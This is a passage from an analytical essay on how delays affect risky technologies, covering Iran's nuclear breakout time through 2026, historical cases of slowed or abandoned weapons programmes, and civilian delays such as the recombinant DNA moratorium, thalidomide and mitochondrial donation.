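The main benefit of a longer breakout time is that other governments find out about a bomb effort sooner, even if the earliest date for a bomb hardly changes. The other steps in building a bomb are easier to hide than enrichment at a site with inspectors. A state with a one-week breakout time could do most of the weapon work in secret and produce the enriched uranium at the end, so other governments might learn of the plan only in the last week. If producing the uranium takes a year, inspectors have a year to see it.

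### Is it a good measure?

The estimate assumes that Iran would use the sites it has declared to inspectors, but the US government long thought secret sites were more likely. Breakout using only secret sites would take much longer, according to Defense One, because Iran would have to do without its declared uranium and centrifuges. But extra time doesn't help if nobody knows the site exists, so the agreement also let inspectors monitor the workshops that made centrifuges and gave them wider access to places Iran had not declared.

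Once Iran had enough enriched uranium gas for a bomb, it would still have to turn the gas into metal, shape the metal, assemble the weapon and fit it to a missile. One bomb might not be much use, and the Arms Control Association thinks it very unlikely that Iran would risk sanctions or an attack for a single untested weapon. Making several would take more material and time, and would give other governments a better chance of noticing.

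Estimates of the remaining time differ widely. According to an Israeli assessment leaked in June 2020, Iran would need six months to produce the material for a bomb and about two years to produce a bomb. In 2023 America's most senior military officer, General Mark Milley, said Iran would need several months to produce an actual weapon, but did not explain his assumptions.

Breakout time measures what a state could do, which may be very different from what it intends. The Arms Control Association warns that focusing on breakout time makes a bomb seem inevitable and military strikes seem necessary before a state has produced enough material for one. Strikes might persuade the state that it needs a bomb to deter more.

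The measure survived partly because it was politically convenient. FPRI's *Seven Problems with John Kerry's Iranian Nuclear Clock* (2015) predicted that this "seemingly tangible metric" would be the big selling point when Kerry, then secretary of state, presented the agreement to a sceptical Congress. A State Department official later acknowledged that the measure had helped with "explaining the deal and selling it politically", but also called it useful for setting negotiating goals. That seems fair, since breakout time is a sensible way to compare different limits on centrifuges and uranium, even though it is a poor forecast of when a country will have nuclear weapons.

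### From a year to a week

President Trump withdrew the United States from the agreement in May 2018 and restored American sanctions. Iran kept to the limits for another year, then began to exceed them in stages.

| Date | Estimated breakout time |
|---|---|
| Before the interim deal of November 2013 | 2 to 3 months |
| January 2019, with Iran still complying | About 12 months |
| June 2020 | 3 to 6 months |
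| March 2022 | As little as one week |
| May 2025 | Probably less than one week |

Iran's breakout time shortened at first because the country had a larger stock of low-enriched uranium and more centrifuges. Later Iran enriched uranium to 60 percent and installed many advanced centrifuges.

State Department officials said that going back to the old limits would have increased Iran's breakout time, but not to a full year, because Iran had learned how to run better centrifuges. Engineers keep that knowledge even when an agreement requires their country to give up uranium and machines.

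Iran did not use its short breakout time to produce weapons-grade uranium. The Arms Control Association argued in 2020 that Iran was breaking the limits step by step to put pressure on the other parties, since it notified inspectors in advance and most of the steps were reversible. In 2025 American intelligence agencies still judged that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon. By then Iran had spent more than three years about a week away from a bomb's worth of material, which supports the criticism that breakout time is a poor guide to intentions.

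But inspection had weakened during the same period. In February 2021 Iran stopped the extra monitoring that came with the agreement, including access to its centrifuge workshops. Inspectors could still visit its declared enrichment plants, so they might have seen a breakout begin there, but governments would have had only days to respond.

### What inspectors can no longer see

Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites from 13 to 24 June 2025, and the United States joined on 22 June. The strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating. The US government said in its 2025 National Security Strategy that the strikes had "significantly degraded" the nuclear programme, but in its 2026 National Defense Strategy it said they had "obliterated" it (Congressional Research Service, *U.S. Military Operations Against Iran's Missile and Nuclear Programs*, 2026).

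American analysts estimated that summer that Iran would need up to a year to build a nuclear weapon. Reuters journalists Slattery, Landay and Banco reported that the estimate was unchanged in May 2026, after two months of a second war. The estimate covers building a whole weapon, so it isn't comparable to the earlier breakout time of less than a week.

The attacks also ended most inspections. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors for their safety, and in July 2025 Iran passed a law suspending cooperation. The two sides agreed in September on how to resume inspections, but Iran cancelled that agreement in November, on the day the IAEA's board passed a resolution asking for reports on Iran's uranium.

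The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (June 2026) estimates that just before the first attacks Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60 percent. IAEA inspectors had verified all but 8 kg of this. Iran also had 184.1 kg enriched to 20 percent and about six tonnes enriched to no more than 5 percent. The IAEA can no longer tell how much of this uranium is left, what form it is in or where it is.

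The Arms Control Association's *The U.S. War on Iran* (2026) reports that the International Atomic Energy Agency believes a little over 200 kg of Iran's 60 percent enriched uranium is in tunnels at Isfahan, enough for about five weapons after further enrichment. The rest may be at other bombed sites. Iran could also have moved some elsewhere, since each canister is only about the size of a scuba tank and Iran had told the agency that it was taking special measures to protect its nuclear material.

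Inspectors also do not know how many centrifuges Iran has, because they lost access to the workshops in 2021. Iran declared a fourth enrichment plant, at Isfahan, on 12 June 2025. Inspectors planned to visit the next day, but the bombing began first. In November 2026 the IAEA said it still did not know the plant's exact location or whether it held nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

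Nobody outside Iran can therefore reliably estimate its breakout time. If Iran has no working centrifuges, it would first have to build or repair a plant. If it has both the 60 percent uranium and some hidden centrifuges, it would need far less time. Uranium at 60 percent needs so little further enrichment that a plant one tenth the size of the one allowed under the agreement could finish in about six weeks. Destroying most of a country's centrifuges does much less to lengthen its breakout time if its most enriched uranium survives.

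The year that Iran might now need is also worth less than the year under the agreement. Inspectors would probably have noticed a breakout in 2016 soon after it began, whereas other governments would now have to rely on satellites and spies. American officials are reportedly confident that they would see an attempt to remove uranium from the Isfahan tunnels, but they can only watch places they know about, and some of the uranium may be somewhere else.

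The second war began on 28 February 2026, when the United States and Israel attacked Iran two days after a round of nuclear talks in Geneva. A ceasefire followed on 8 April. In a memorandum signed on 18 June, Iran reaffirmed that it would not develop nuclear weapons, and the two countries gave themselves 60 days to agree on its nuclear programme and sanctions. They missed the 17 August deadline, according to Xinhua's *Tehran never leaves negotiating table, ready to engage in talks* (2026).

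*West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026) reported on 19 November that inspectors had visited only the undamaged Bushehr power station in the previous quarter. American and Iranian officials have both said that Iran has not resumed enrichment, but the IAEA cannot check this. Iran also refuses to send its uranium abroad, and Mohsen Rezaei, the secretary of its Supreme National Security Council, said it would not remove "a single atom", according to RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country* (2026). In early December Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, said the country was willing to negotiate if the United States was sincere, and also ready for another war.

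### Did the agreement only postpone the problem?

Critics of the 2015 agreement objected that its limits would end on fixed dates, whether or not Iran had become less likely to want a bomb. Once the limits on centrifuges expired, Iran could legally build a much larger enrichment programme, with years of sanctions relief to help pay for it, and a breakout would then start from a stronger position.

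The Institute for Science and International Security (2016), an American research group, studied a leaked plan for expanding Iran's enrichment between years 9 and 13 of the agreement and estimated that breakout time would fall to four months by year 13, around 2029. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Can Iran Gain Nuclear Weapons Capability While Complying with the Deal?* asked when Iran's breakout time could fall to four weeks, which it treated as short enough to count as a nuclear weapons capability.

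Supporters could answer that delay was the aim. American negotiators had instructions to get a breakout time of one year and keep it there for a decade or more. Neither the agreement nor bombing could remove Iran's nuclear knowledge, but governments could use the decade to make a bomb less attractive to Iran, for example through trade and talks on regional security. James Clapper, then the US director of national intelligence, told Congress in 2012 that Iran weighed the costs and benefits of its nuclear decisions, which gave other countries a chance to influence them.

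Even by the critics' figure, Iran would have needed four months to produce a bomb's worth of material in 2029, longer than the two or three months it had needed in 2013. The agreement would by then have provided a decade of longer warning. The stronger criticism is that the limits on uranium stocks and enrichment levels would end in 2031, after which the warning could become very short.

Tying the end of the limits to Iran's conduct would have dealt with this better than setting a date. For example, the limits could have stayed until inspectors had accounted for all of Iran's past nuclear work. But Iran would have had less reason to sign such an agreement, since it might never have regained the right to a normal civilian programme. Without expiry dates, there may have been no agreement and therefore no limits.

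The agreement's expiry dates were never fairly tested, because it had already collapsed when its first limits on enrichment were due to end in January 2026. Countries also dispute whether the UN resolution behind it has expired. Britain, France and Germany used the resolution's procedure for restoring UN sanctions in September 2025, while China maintains that the resolution ended on 18 October 2025, according to the UN Security Council's *Non-proliferation* transcript.

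Critics of the nuclear agreement had expected Iran's breakout time to fall to four months in 2029. The United States withdrew in 2018, and by 2022 the breakout time was about a week. Leaving the agreement therefore brought on a worse version of the problem the critics had warned about, and much sooner. This counts heavily against the withdrawal, but it doesn't prove that the limits could have expired safely. Whether they could have would have depended on whether Iran and its rivals used the extra years to give Iran less reason to want a bomb.

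## Do nuclear programmes that are slowed down get abandoned?

In March 1963 four countries had nuclear weapons. Kennedy (1963), in *The President's News Conference*, said there might be ten by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975. Today there are nine. If delay explains part of the difference, it can prevent a weapon as well as postpone one, because some governments will give up before they finish.

The difference alone doesn't prove this. Kennedy was arguing for a test ban, and his numbers were a warning about what might happen "unless we are successful". Most of the countries people worried about also never seriously tried to build a bomb. Jacques Hymans's *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions* (2012) counts only 17 governments that ever launched a dedicated effort, 12 of them by 1975. Even if all 12 had succeeded by then, the total would have been below Kennedy's lower figure for that year.

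### How delay could change the outcome

A slower programme usually costs more, and each extra year is another chance for something to change. The leader who wanted the bomb may die, a rival may become less threatening, or an ally may offer protection. Brazil gave up its programme in 1990, after 12 years. By then, civilians had replaced its military rulers and relations with Argentina had improved.

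Suppose a government has a 5 percent chance each year of abandoning its nuclear programme. A programme that needs seven years then has a 30 percent chance of ending before it produces a bomb, and one that needs 17 years has a 58 percent chance.

But the way outsiders delay a programme may also change how much its government wants a bomb. If an attack adds those ten years but makes the government more determined, so that the yearly chance of giving up falls to 2.5 percent, the chance of abandonment is only 35 percent. If the yearly chance falls below about 2 percent, the attack makes the government more likely to end up with a bomb, though later.

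A delay of a few years could matter a great deal if it pushes a programme into a political upheaval. China tested its first bomb in 1964, three years ahead of schedule and two years before the Cultural Revolution. Hymans argues in *The Threat of Nuclear Proliferation* that if the programme had kept to its schedule, China probably wouldn't have had a bomb even by the end of that decade-long upheaval, because its scientists would have been sent to work on farms. This seems too confident, since China managed to test a hydrogen bomb in 1967, a year into the Cultural Revolution.

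### South Korea, Taiwan and Libya

South Korea is probably the best example of a delay that ended in abandonment. President Park Chung-hee began a secret weapons programme around 1970, as the United States prepared to withdraw one of its two army divisions from the country. He planned to buy a Canadian research reactor and a French plant for extracting plutonium from used reactor fuel.

In 1974 India tested a nuclear device made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied, and exporters became more careful. Canada dropped the sale to South Korea. The United States pressed France to cancel the plant and warned Park that he was risking American loans for civilian reactors and the alliance. South Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1975 and gave up the French plant in early 1976. By Hymans's count, the programme lasted eight years.

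Blocking the sales kept Park from getting plutonium while the United States bargained with him, but South Korea also had a reason to stop, because it relied on American troops for its defence. President Carter planned to withdraw the remaining ground forces but shelved the plan in 1979. Some interest in the technology survived. In 2004 the South Korean government disclosed that its scientists had secretly separated a tiny amount of plutonium in 1982 and enriched a little uranium in 2000.

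The United States had to stop Taiwan's nuclear weapons programme twice. Taiwan became interested in a bomb after China's 1964 test, and bought a Canadian research reactor similar to India's. In 1976 and 1977 American officials made it promise not to extract plutonium and to close the laboratory where it could have done so. Taiwan quietly resumed work in the 1980s. In January 1988 Chang Hsien-yi, a senior nuclear scientist who was informing for the CIA, fled to the United States. The American government then made Taiwan shut the reactor down.

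The first intervention had gained about ten years without ending Taiwan's interest in nuclear weapons. By the time of the second, Taiwan was becoming a democracy, its long-serving president had just died, and it still depended on American arms. Hymans doesn't include Taiwan among his 17 cases, because he thinks it only explored the option of building nuclear weapons.

Libya gave up its nuclear weapons programme after 33 years, but delay had not reduced its interest. Muammar Gaddafi began looking for a bomb in 1970, but Libya had few trained engineers and most suppliers turned it away. In the late 1990s it sped up the programme, buying centrifuge parts and later a bomb design from the smuggling network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan. In October 2003, when Libya was already in secret talks with Britain and the United States, British and American officials had a ship carrying centrifuge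 parts diverted and searched. Gaddafi renounced the programme that December.

When Gaddafi gave up Libya's nuclear programme in 2003, he wanted an end to sanctions, and the invasion of Iraq that year may have frightened him. The programme's long delay mattered because he still had no bomb when he decided that better relations with the West were worth more to him than getting one. The same bargain is harder to offer now because NATO aircraft helped rebels overthrow Gaddafi in 2011, and North Korea has used his fate as an argument for keeping its weapons.

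### Osirak

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed the centrepiece of Iraq's nuclear programme, Osirak, a research reactor that France was building near Baghdad. France then refused to help Iraq further, according to *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2012).

Braut-Hegghammer (2011), in *Revisiting Osirak*, concludes that the raid on the Osirak reactor triggered a secret weapons programme that had not existed before, but also forced Iraq to take a slower and more difficult technical route. According to USC Dornsife, her study drew on interviews with Iraqi scientists and described the earlier effort as "both directionless and disorganized". In *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, an International Security policy brief, she adds that Iraq had wanted Osirak for the experience, which it would need if it later acquired a reactor better suited to making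 plutonium.

Estimates of the cost of Iraq's expanded nuclear programme differ by a factor of ten. The political scientist Dan Reiter, quoted in Hot Air's *The Osirak attack backfired and so will an attack on Iran* (2012), says the programme grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. Hymans puts the cost at roughly $1 billion over nearly a decade.

They also disagree about what Iraq got for the money. Braut-Hegghammer thinks it was on the threshold of a nuclear weapons capability by 1991, in which case the raid may have brought an Iraqi bomb closer. Hymans says Iraq had made only tiny quantities of enriched uranium, none of it highly enriched. If he is right, Iraq's greater determination achieved little, and a defender of the raid could argue that the attack pushed Iraq into a method its engineers could not master. But that defence works only if Iraq would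 otherwise have used Osirak to make a bomb, which would have been difficult with international inspectors and French technicians watching.

The 1991 Gulf War and the inspections that followed ended Iraq's nuclear programme, so nobody found out whether Iraq would have finished it or abandoned it on its own.

### Stuxnet

Sabotage can slow a programme without an open attack. Stuxnet, a computer worm reportedly created by the United States and Israel, changed the speed of centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant until they broke. The Institute for Science and International Security estimated in 2010 that the worm might have destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges, roughly a tenth of those installed. At 0.9 separative work units a year each, those machines together would have done less than a fifth of the enrichment work needed for one bomb in a year.

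The journalist David Sanger reported in 2012 that Obama administration officials estimated the sabotage had set Iran back by 18 months to two years. Some experts were more sceptical, because Iran soon replaced the machines and its output recovered. Ivanka Barzashka, a researcher at King's College London, argued in 2013 that Stuxnet might even have helped Iran by exposing weaknesses that its engineers could then fix.

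These estimates partly measure different things. Rising output shows that Iran recovered, but it might have expanded faster if its engineers had not spent months trying to work out why their centrifuges kept failing. A two-year delay seems long for the loss of a tenth of the machines, though, and the officials who gave that figure had a reason to present the operation as a success. Iran did not abandon enrichment. It accepted limits in 2015, after years of sanctions and negotiations, and nobody can say how much the sabotage contributed to that decision.

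### Why did later programmes take longer?

Hymans compared all 17 dedicated programmes. The seven that began before 1970 all succeeded, taking about seven years on average. Of the ten that began in 1970 or later, only three succeeded, taking about 17 years on average.

| Programme | Began | Years it lasted | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa | 1974 | 5 | Bomb |
| Syria | 2001 | 6 | Abandoned |
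| South Korea | 1970 | 8 | Abandoned |
| Iraq | 1982 | 9 | Abandoned |
| Brazil | 1978 | 12 | Abandoned |
| Yugoslavia | 1974 | 13 | Abandoned |
| Pakistan | 1972 | 18 | Bomb |
| North Korea | 1980 | 29 | Bomb |
| Libya | 1970 | 33 | Abandoned |
| Iran | 1985 | 26 by 2011 | Unresolved |

If the six countries that gave up had worked as fast as the earlier ones, five of them would have had a bomb before the date they stopped. This is good evidence that slowness can change the outcome. But Pakistan and North Korea kept going for longer than five of the six abandoned programmes lasted, so a long delay doesn't reliably make a government give up. South Africa, the fastest of the ten, later dismantled its bombs, so a government can also give up after it succeeds.

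Hymans mostly blames bad management for the slowdown. Leaders generally let scientists make the technical decisions in the early programmes, but in many later ones they interfered and promoted people for loyalty rather than competence. He doubts that the Non-Proliferation Treaty was the main cause, because inspections and export controls were weak until the early 1990s and the slowdown had begun long before then. A lack of money doesn't explain it either, since the countries that failed were richer on average than those that succeeded.

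If Hymans is right, much of the delay was accidental, and the results are better evidence of the effects of slowness than of how well outsiders can cause it. Reviewers in *Roundtable, Volume VI, No. 3* (McAllister, Chase and colleagues, 2013) have questioned his explanation. Matthew Fuhrmann notes that the Soviet Union was the kind of state Hymans expects to fail, yet it built a bomb faster than any country except the United States. Gaurav Kampani asks why Iraq succeeded with missiles and chemical weapons under the same rulers, and suspects that it lacked the skilled workers and industry for a bomb.

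### The selection problem

Programmes that were slow, or that outsiders slowed, differ from other programmes in ways that also affect whether governments give up. Fuhrmann points out that a government with little need for a bomb may pursue it half-heartedly, and gives Brazil as an example. Such a government will probably make slow progress and also quit readily, even if the slow progress doesn't influence its decision.

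Attacks raise a similar problem, because countries choose which programmes to attack. Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010), in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, studied every case they could find between 1941 and 2000 in which a country attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered it. Countries were more likely to do so if they had fought the other country before, if its government was highly autocratic, or if the two had very different foreign policy interests. The prospect of retaliation did not seem to deter them. A later reanalysis of the same data reproduced the estimate for past conflict. The original study explains when countries attack, but it was not designed to measure what attacks achieve.

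Fuhrmann, in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, lists attacks that countries carried out and others that they only considered. Grouping the targets by what happened to them gives a striking result:

| Before it had a bomb, the country was | Countries | Later built a bomb |
|---|---|---|
| Attacked at least once | Germany, Iraq, Iran, Syria | None so far |
| Threatened with an attack that never came | China, India, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan, South Africa | All six |

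The German, Iraqi and Syrian cases don't show that attacks always work. Germany lost a world war, and Iraq lost a war and then had to admit inspectors. Israel could cripple the Iraqi and Syrian programmes by hitting one site in each country, and neither country was close to a bomb. The United States didn't attack China or North Korea, partly because doing so looked too risky, and a country strong enough to deter an attack may also be better able to finish a bomb.

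Selection can also make attacks look worse than they are. Countries tend to attack old enemies, and a state with dangerous enemies has more reason to want a bomb. If it becomes more determined after an attack, some of that determination may come from the rivalry rather than the attack.

*Attacking the Atom* (Kreps and Fuhrmann, 2011) covers 16 attacks on nuclear programmes from 1942 to 2007. It found that peacetime attacks caused a modest delay, while wartime attacks caused less because bombers often missed or did not know where the important sites were. It counts only two peacetime attacks, on Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, so the peacetime finding rests on very little evidence.

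The attacks that caused a delay came long before the target was close to a bomb. Kreps and Fuhrmann note that attacks this early are also the hardest to justify under international law. The attacker probably also knows least about the target's intentions at that stage, and an attack meant to stop a weapons programme may start one, as happened in Iraq.

### Which delays ended in abandonment?

Blocking supplies seems to have worked best when the country seeking a bomb had another way to protect itself. South Korea and Pakistan both ordered plutonium plants from France in the 1970s, and the United States persuaded France not to supply either of them. South Korea had American troops to help defend it, and gave up. Pakistan had lost its eastern half in a war with India in 1971, and had no ally willing to protect it in the same way. It turned to uranium, using centrifuge designs that Khan had taken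 from the Netherlands, and had a bomb by about 1990. American pressure also weakened in the 1980s, when the United States wanted Pakistan's help against Soviet forces in Afghanistan.

Negotiated limits on North Korea's nuclear programme could not make up for a lack of trust. Under a 1994 agreement, the country stopped producing plutonium for eight years in exchange for fuel oil and the promise of two power reactors. The reactors fell years behind schedule, North Korea secretly worked on enriching uranium, and the agreement collapsed. Hymans dates the country's first successful nuclear test to 2009.

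Iraq is the clearest case of a country becoming more determined after a delay, following the attack on its Osirak reactor. Syria seems to have reacted differently, since there is no public evidence that it rebuilt the reactor Israel destroyed in 2007. Braut-Hegghammer suggests that an attack is most likely to discourage a country whose programme has barely begun, because starting again looks too expensive. A country that can already make its own nuclear material can rebuild sooner, and may decide that it needs a bomb to prevent another attack. This hypothesis is plausible, but we can't yet test it against the strikes on Iran since 2025, because inspectors don't know what Iran has done with its uranium.

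Braut-Hegghammer also argues that attacks may backfire in the long run unless the attackers address the other country's fears. The United States addressed South Korea's fears by keeping troops there. Israel could not offer Iraq comparable reassurance because the two countries were still formally at war.

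## Have past delays changed the terms on which a technology arrived?

Many delayed technologies eventually arrive anyway. A delay can still be useful if they arrive on better terms, for instance with safer methods or a regulator able to limit who uses them. Delays had quite different results in four civilian cases, all from the United States or Britain. For each case, it helps to ask what people held back and for how long, what they did in the meantime, on what terms the technology arrived, and what would probably have happened without the delay.

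### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms. They usually put the result, called recombinant DNA, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that was easy to grow and that they had studied for decades, as Invention & Technology's *The Dna Dilemma* explains. But *E. coli* also lives in the human gut, and some scientists worried that a strain carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape from a laboratory and spread.

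In July 1974 a committee led by the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg published an open letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asking scientists to stop two types of experiment. One type gave bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the other inserted DNA from animal viruses. The halt would last until scientists had tried to evaluate the hazards and reached "some resolution of the outstanding questions". No law required anyone to comply and many scientists protested, but the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes the moratorium as "universally observed".

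The moratorium on some recombinant DNA experiments lasted about seven months. In February 1975 around 150 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, and agreed that most of the work could resume with precautions that matched the estimated risk. Some precautions were physical, such as sealed cabinets and filtered air, and others were biological. The geneticist Roy Curtiss spent more than a year breeding a strain of *E. coli* too weak to survive outside the laboratory.

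In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned these principles into guidelines, with four levels of physical containment and three of biological containment. The guidelines prohibited a few experiments entirely. They were binding only on researchers with federal funding, though companies generally followed them too.

NIH began to loosen the guidelines within three years, as evidence accumulated that the laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very hard to make dangerous. In one experiment, published in 1979, scientists put the DNA of a mouse tumour virus into bacteria and gave the bacteria to mice. These mice caught the virus far less readily than mice given the virus itself. By the early 1980s most recombinant DNA experiments were exempt or needed only ordinary precautions. In 1982, eight years after the letter, American regulators approved human insulin made by engineered bacteria.

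Critics say the scientists overrated the risk. James Watson, who had signed the letter, soon regretted it and campaigned against the rules, and nobody has traced an epidemic to a recombinant organism. The original halt was still reasonable, because nobody knew in 1974 how things would turn out and the delay was only seven months. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* notes that the techniques had no practical application yet, so the halt did not deprive patients of an existing treatment.

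The strict containment that followed is harder to defend. In 1978 a Harvard team flew to a British military laboratory to work on the human insulin gene because it had no suitable laboratory at home. Genentech avoided the strictest rules by building the gene from chemicals, and made human insulin first. Even the mouse experiment had to wait for a maximum-containment laboratory, although it was meant to test whether such laboratories were necessary. NIH could have given top priority to experiments that tested the hazard.

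The other criticism is that the meeting left out the public. A few lawyers and some journalists attended, but nearly everyone with a say was a scientist, and many of them wanted to resume their research. The organisers also kept biological weapons and the genetic alteration of people off the agenda. Senator Edward Kennedy complained that scientists were making public policy in private.

In July 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT while a panel of residents studied them. The panel took about as long as the scientists' moratorium had lasted, and it accepted the NIH guidelines with a few extra safeguards. Involving the public earlier might therefore have made little difference to laboratory safety, but it would have mattered more for the questions the organisers had left out.

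Without the letter, laboratories would have gone ahead with the experiments. Probably nobody would have been harmed, given what biologists know now. NIH might still have written rules, but later, and perhaps in a hurry after an accident. Congress considered many bills to regulate the research in 1977 and 1978 but passed none, partly because the guidelines already existed. But the letter had also caused much of the alarm that led to those bills.

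NIH's 1976 rules were probably stricter than the danger required, but NIH could revise them in months. If Congress had written them into law, biologists might have waited decades for a change, as food manufacturers did with the Delaney Clause.

### Thalidomide

The German company Chemie Grünenthal began selling thalidomide as a sedative in 1957, and many pregnant women took it for morning sickness. In September 1960 its American partner, Richardson-Merrell, applied to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for permission to sell it in the United States. According to the Embryo Project Encyclopedia's *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)*, the company recommended it for problems including tuberculosis, alcoholism and poor schoolwork.

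Frances Kelsey, who had joined the FDA a month earlier, reviewed the application. At the time, a company could start selling a new drug if the FDA raised no objection within 60 days. Kelsey repeatedly found the evidence of safety incomplete, and each time the company had to submit more and the 60 days began again. She first worried about nerve damage and later asked whether the drug was safe in pregnancy, but she did not know that it caused birth defects. Doctors in Germany and Australia reported the link in late 1961, about 14 months after the application, and the company gave up on the application.

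The FDA had limited powers, as Global Health NOW points out, and did not stop the company from giving samples to more than a thousand doctors, supposedly for research. WETA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey* (2026) reports 17 American babies with birth defects from thalidomide, compared with more than 2,500 in Germany.

The German figure allows a rough estimate of what Kelsey prevented. Thalidomide was on sale in West Germany for about four years and harmed an average of around 625 babies a year, out of about a million births. The United States had more than four million births a year. If American women had used the drug at the average German rate, one year of sales would have harmed roughly 2,700 babies. The number could have been lower, because new drugs take time to catch on, or higher, because the company had broad plans for it.

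The delay worked because other countries were already using thalidomide, and evidence that it caused birth defects emerged there while Americans waited. If every country had waited, nobody would have learned about the defects from the drug's use. But better testing could have revealed them without all those injuries. In 1962 a British researcher produced similar defects by giving thalidomide to pregnant rabbits.

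The near miss also changed the terms for every later drug. Senator Estes Kefauver had spent years trying to pass a drug industry law, mainly because of high prices. In July 1962 a newspaper reported Kelsey's story, and in October Congress unanimously passed a revised version of his bill. Companies now had to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe, and they could not sell it until the FDA actively approved it. Doctors running trials generally had to get their patients' consent. Thalidomide was a good sedative, so the effectiveness requirement would not have kept it out. Critics also argue that the slower approvals have caused deaths by delaying useful drugs.

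Thalidomide reached the American market for a different purpose. In 1964 an Israeli dermatologist, Jacob Sheskin, gave it to leprosy patients to help them sleep and noticed that their painful skin lesions cleared up. The FDA (1998) reported that 70 to 80 percent of patients with this complication of leprosy improved on thalidomide in controlled trials, compared with about 25 percent on a placebo. The agency approved the drug for this one use in July 1998, almost 38 years after the first application for approval.

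The FDA approved thalidomide with what DePalma (1998) calls "unprecedented restrictions" on its distribution in *FDA Approves the New Thalidomide*. Only registered doctors could prescribe it and only registered pharmacists could dispense it, no more than four weeks' supply at a time. Women who could become pregnant had to use contraception and take regular pregnancy tests. One practical reason to permit a controlled supply was that some people with AIDS were already buying the drug illegally. In Brazil, where control was looser, doctors kept using thalidomide for leprosy, and it went on causing birth defects for decades after the rest of the world knew the danger.

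Kelsey's delay protected American babies in 1961 and helped bring about the 1962 law. It contributed much less to the 1998 restrictions, which depended on knowledge of the birth defects from countries that had not delayed the drug.

### Mitochondrial donation

Mitochondria are the parts of a cell that supply most of its energy. They have a small amount of their own DNA, which children inherit from their mothers, and faults in it can cause incurable and sometimes fatal diseases. Researchers in Newcastle developed a way to avoid passing on these faults. They fertilise the mother's egg and a donor's egg, then replace the nuclear DNA in the donor's egg with the nuclear DNA from the mother's. The child's nuclear DNA comes from the two parents, but almost all of its mitochondria come from the donor.

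British law already prohibited doctors from using such embryos to start a pregnancy, although scientists could study them under licence. In 2008 Parliament gave ministers the power to propose an exception for mitochondrial disease. The fertility regulator, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), then convened experts to review the science in 2011, 2013 and 2014, and consulted the public. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics reviewed the ethics separately. Both houses of Parliament approved the exception by large majorities in February 2015. According to Scientific American, the votes followed more than a decade of research and debate.

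The terms were narrow. A clinic needs a licence to offer the treatment, and only Newcastle's clinic has one. A committee of the regulator, the HFEA, also has to approve each patient. The HFEA (2025) says it does so where the family has no other option, and that it had approved 35 patients by 1 July 2025.

Later that month the Newcastle team reported its first results. Seven women had given birth to eight babies, including identical twins, and none showed signs of mitochondrial disease, according to Newcastle Hospitals. Scientific American reports that 22 women had undergone the procedure. Some babies had inherited a small share of their mother's faulty mitochondria, but doctors did not expect these levels to make them ill. The oldest child was just over two, so the team is still following the children's health.

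Ten years passed between the vote and the results, and in that time some women with faulty mitochondria will have become too old for the treatment. The strict terms also failed to keep the public well informed. *UK Researchers Announce Eight Babies Born Through Three-Person IVF, but Questions Remain*, from the Center for Genetics and Society, an American group critical of the technique, complains that before 2025 people outside the programme had little to go on except a 2023 newspaper report that some births had taken place. The clinic had to protect patients' privacy, but a regulator that licenses a technique this cautiously could require regular anonymised reports.

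Other countries give some idea of what happens without such a process. Since late 2015 the US Congress has barred the FDA from considering applications to use the technique. In 2016 a New York fertility doctor, John Zhang, announced that he had used a related method for a Jordanian couple and transferred the embryo in Mexico, where he said there were no rules. The baby seemed healthy, but the parents declined further tests unless he became ill, so doctors could not learn whether his level of faulty mitochondria would rise. Clinics in Ukraine later offered mitochondrial replacement as a treatment for infertility, with much weaker evidence that it would help.

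The American ban therefore delayed the technique at home without preparing anyone for its arrival, and doctors could evade it by travelling abroad. The British process limited the technique to the families with the strongest reason to use it and made long-term study part of the treatment. It also gave other governments an example, and Australia passed a similar law in 2022, according to AusSMC's *First babies born in the UK through mitochondrial donation*.

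The technique was illegal in Britain until Parliament acted, so without the reviews it would probably have stayed banned. The reviews may even have sped up its arrival by giving hesitant politicians a reason to vote for it.

### Supersonic flight over land

An aircraft flying faster than sound creates shock waves that people on the ground hear as a loud crack, called a sonic boom. In 1964 the American government had military jets make more than 1,200 booms over Oklahoma City in six months. About a quarter of the residents surveyed said they could never learn to live with the booms. In 1973 the Federal Aviation Administration banned civil aircraft from flying faster than sound over the United States without special permission.

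The ban was a reasonable response to the aircraft of the time. Concorde, the only supersonic airliner that Western airlines flew, produced a sonic boom across a strip of land about 50 miles wide. Airlines could still fly it to New York and Washington if it slowed down before reaching the coast.

The problem was that the rule limited speed, so even an aircraft that made no audible boom would break it. The FAA's *Enabling Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026) says that officials had not meant to prohibit supersonic speed itself. In 1973 they could not monitor or control booms well enough, and researchers could not say what level people would accept. Officials expected that aircraft might one day fly supersonically without a boom reaching the ground. But the rule set no review date, and the FAA did not say what evidence would end the ban.

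In 1990 the FAA proposed noise limits for supersonic aircraft at take-off and landing, then withdrew them four years later because it wanted more research. Congress told the FAA in 2018 to take the lead on supersonic rules. The agency proposed new take-off and landing limits in 2020, but then turned to negotiating an international standard. The ban on supersonic speeds stayed in place throughout.

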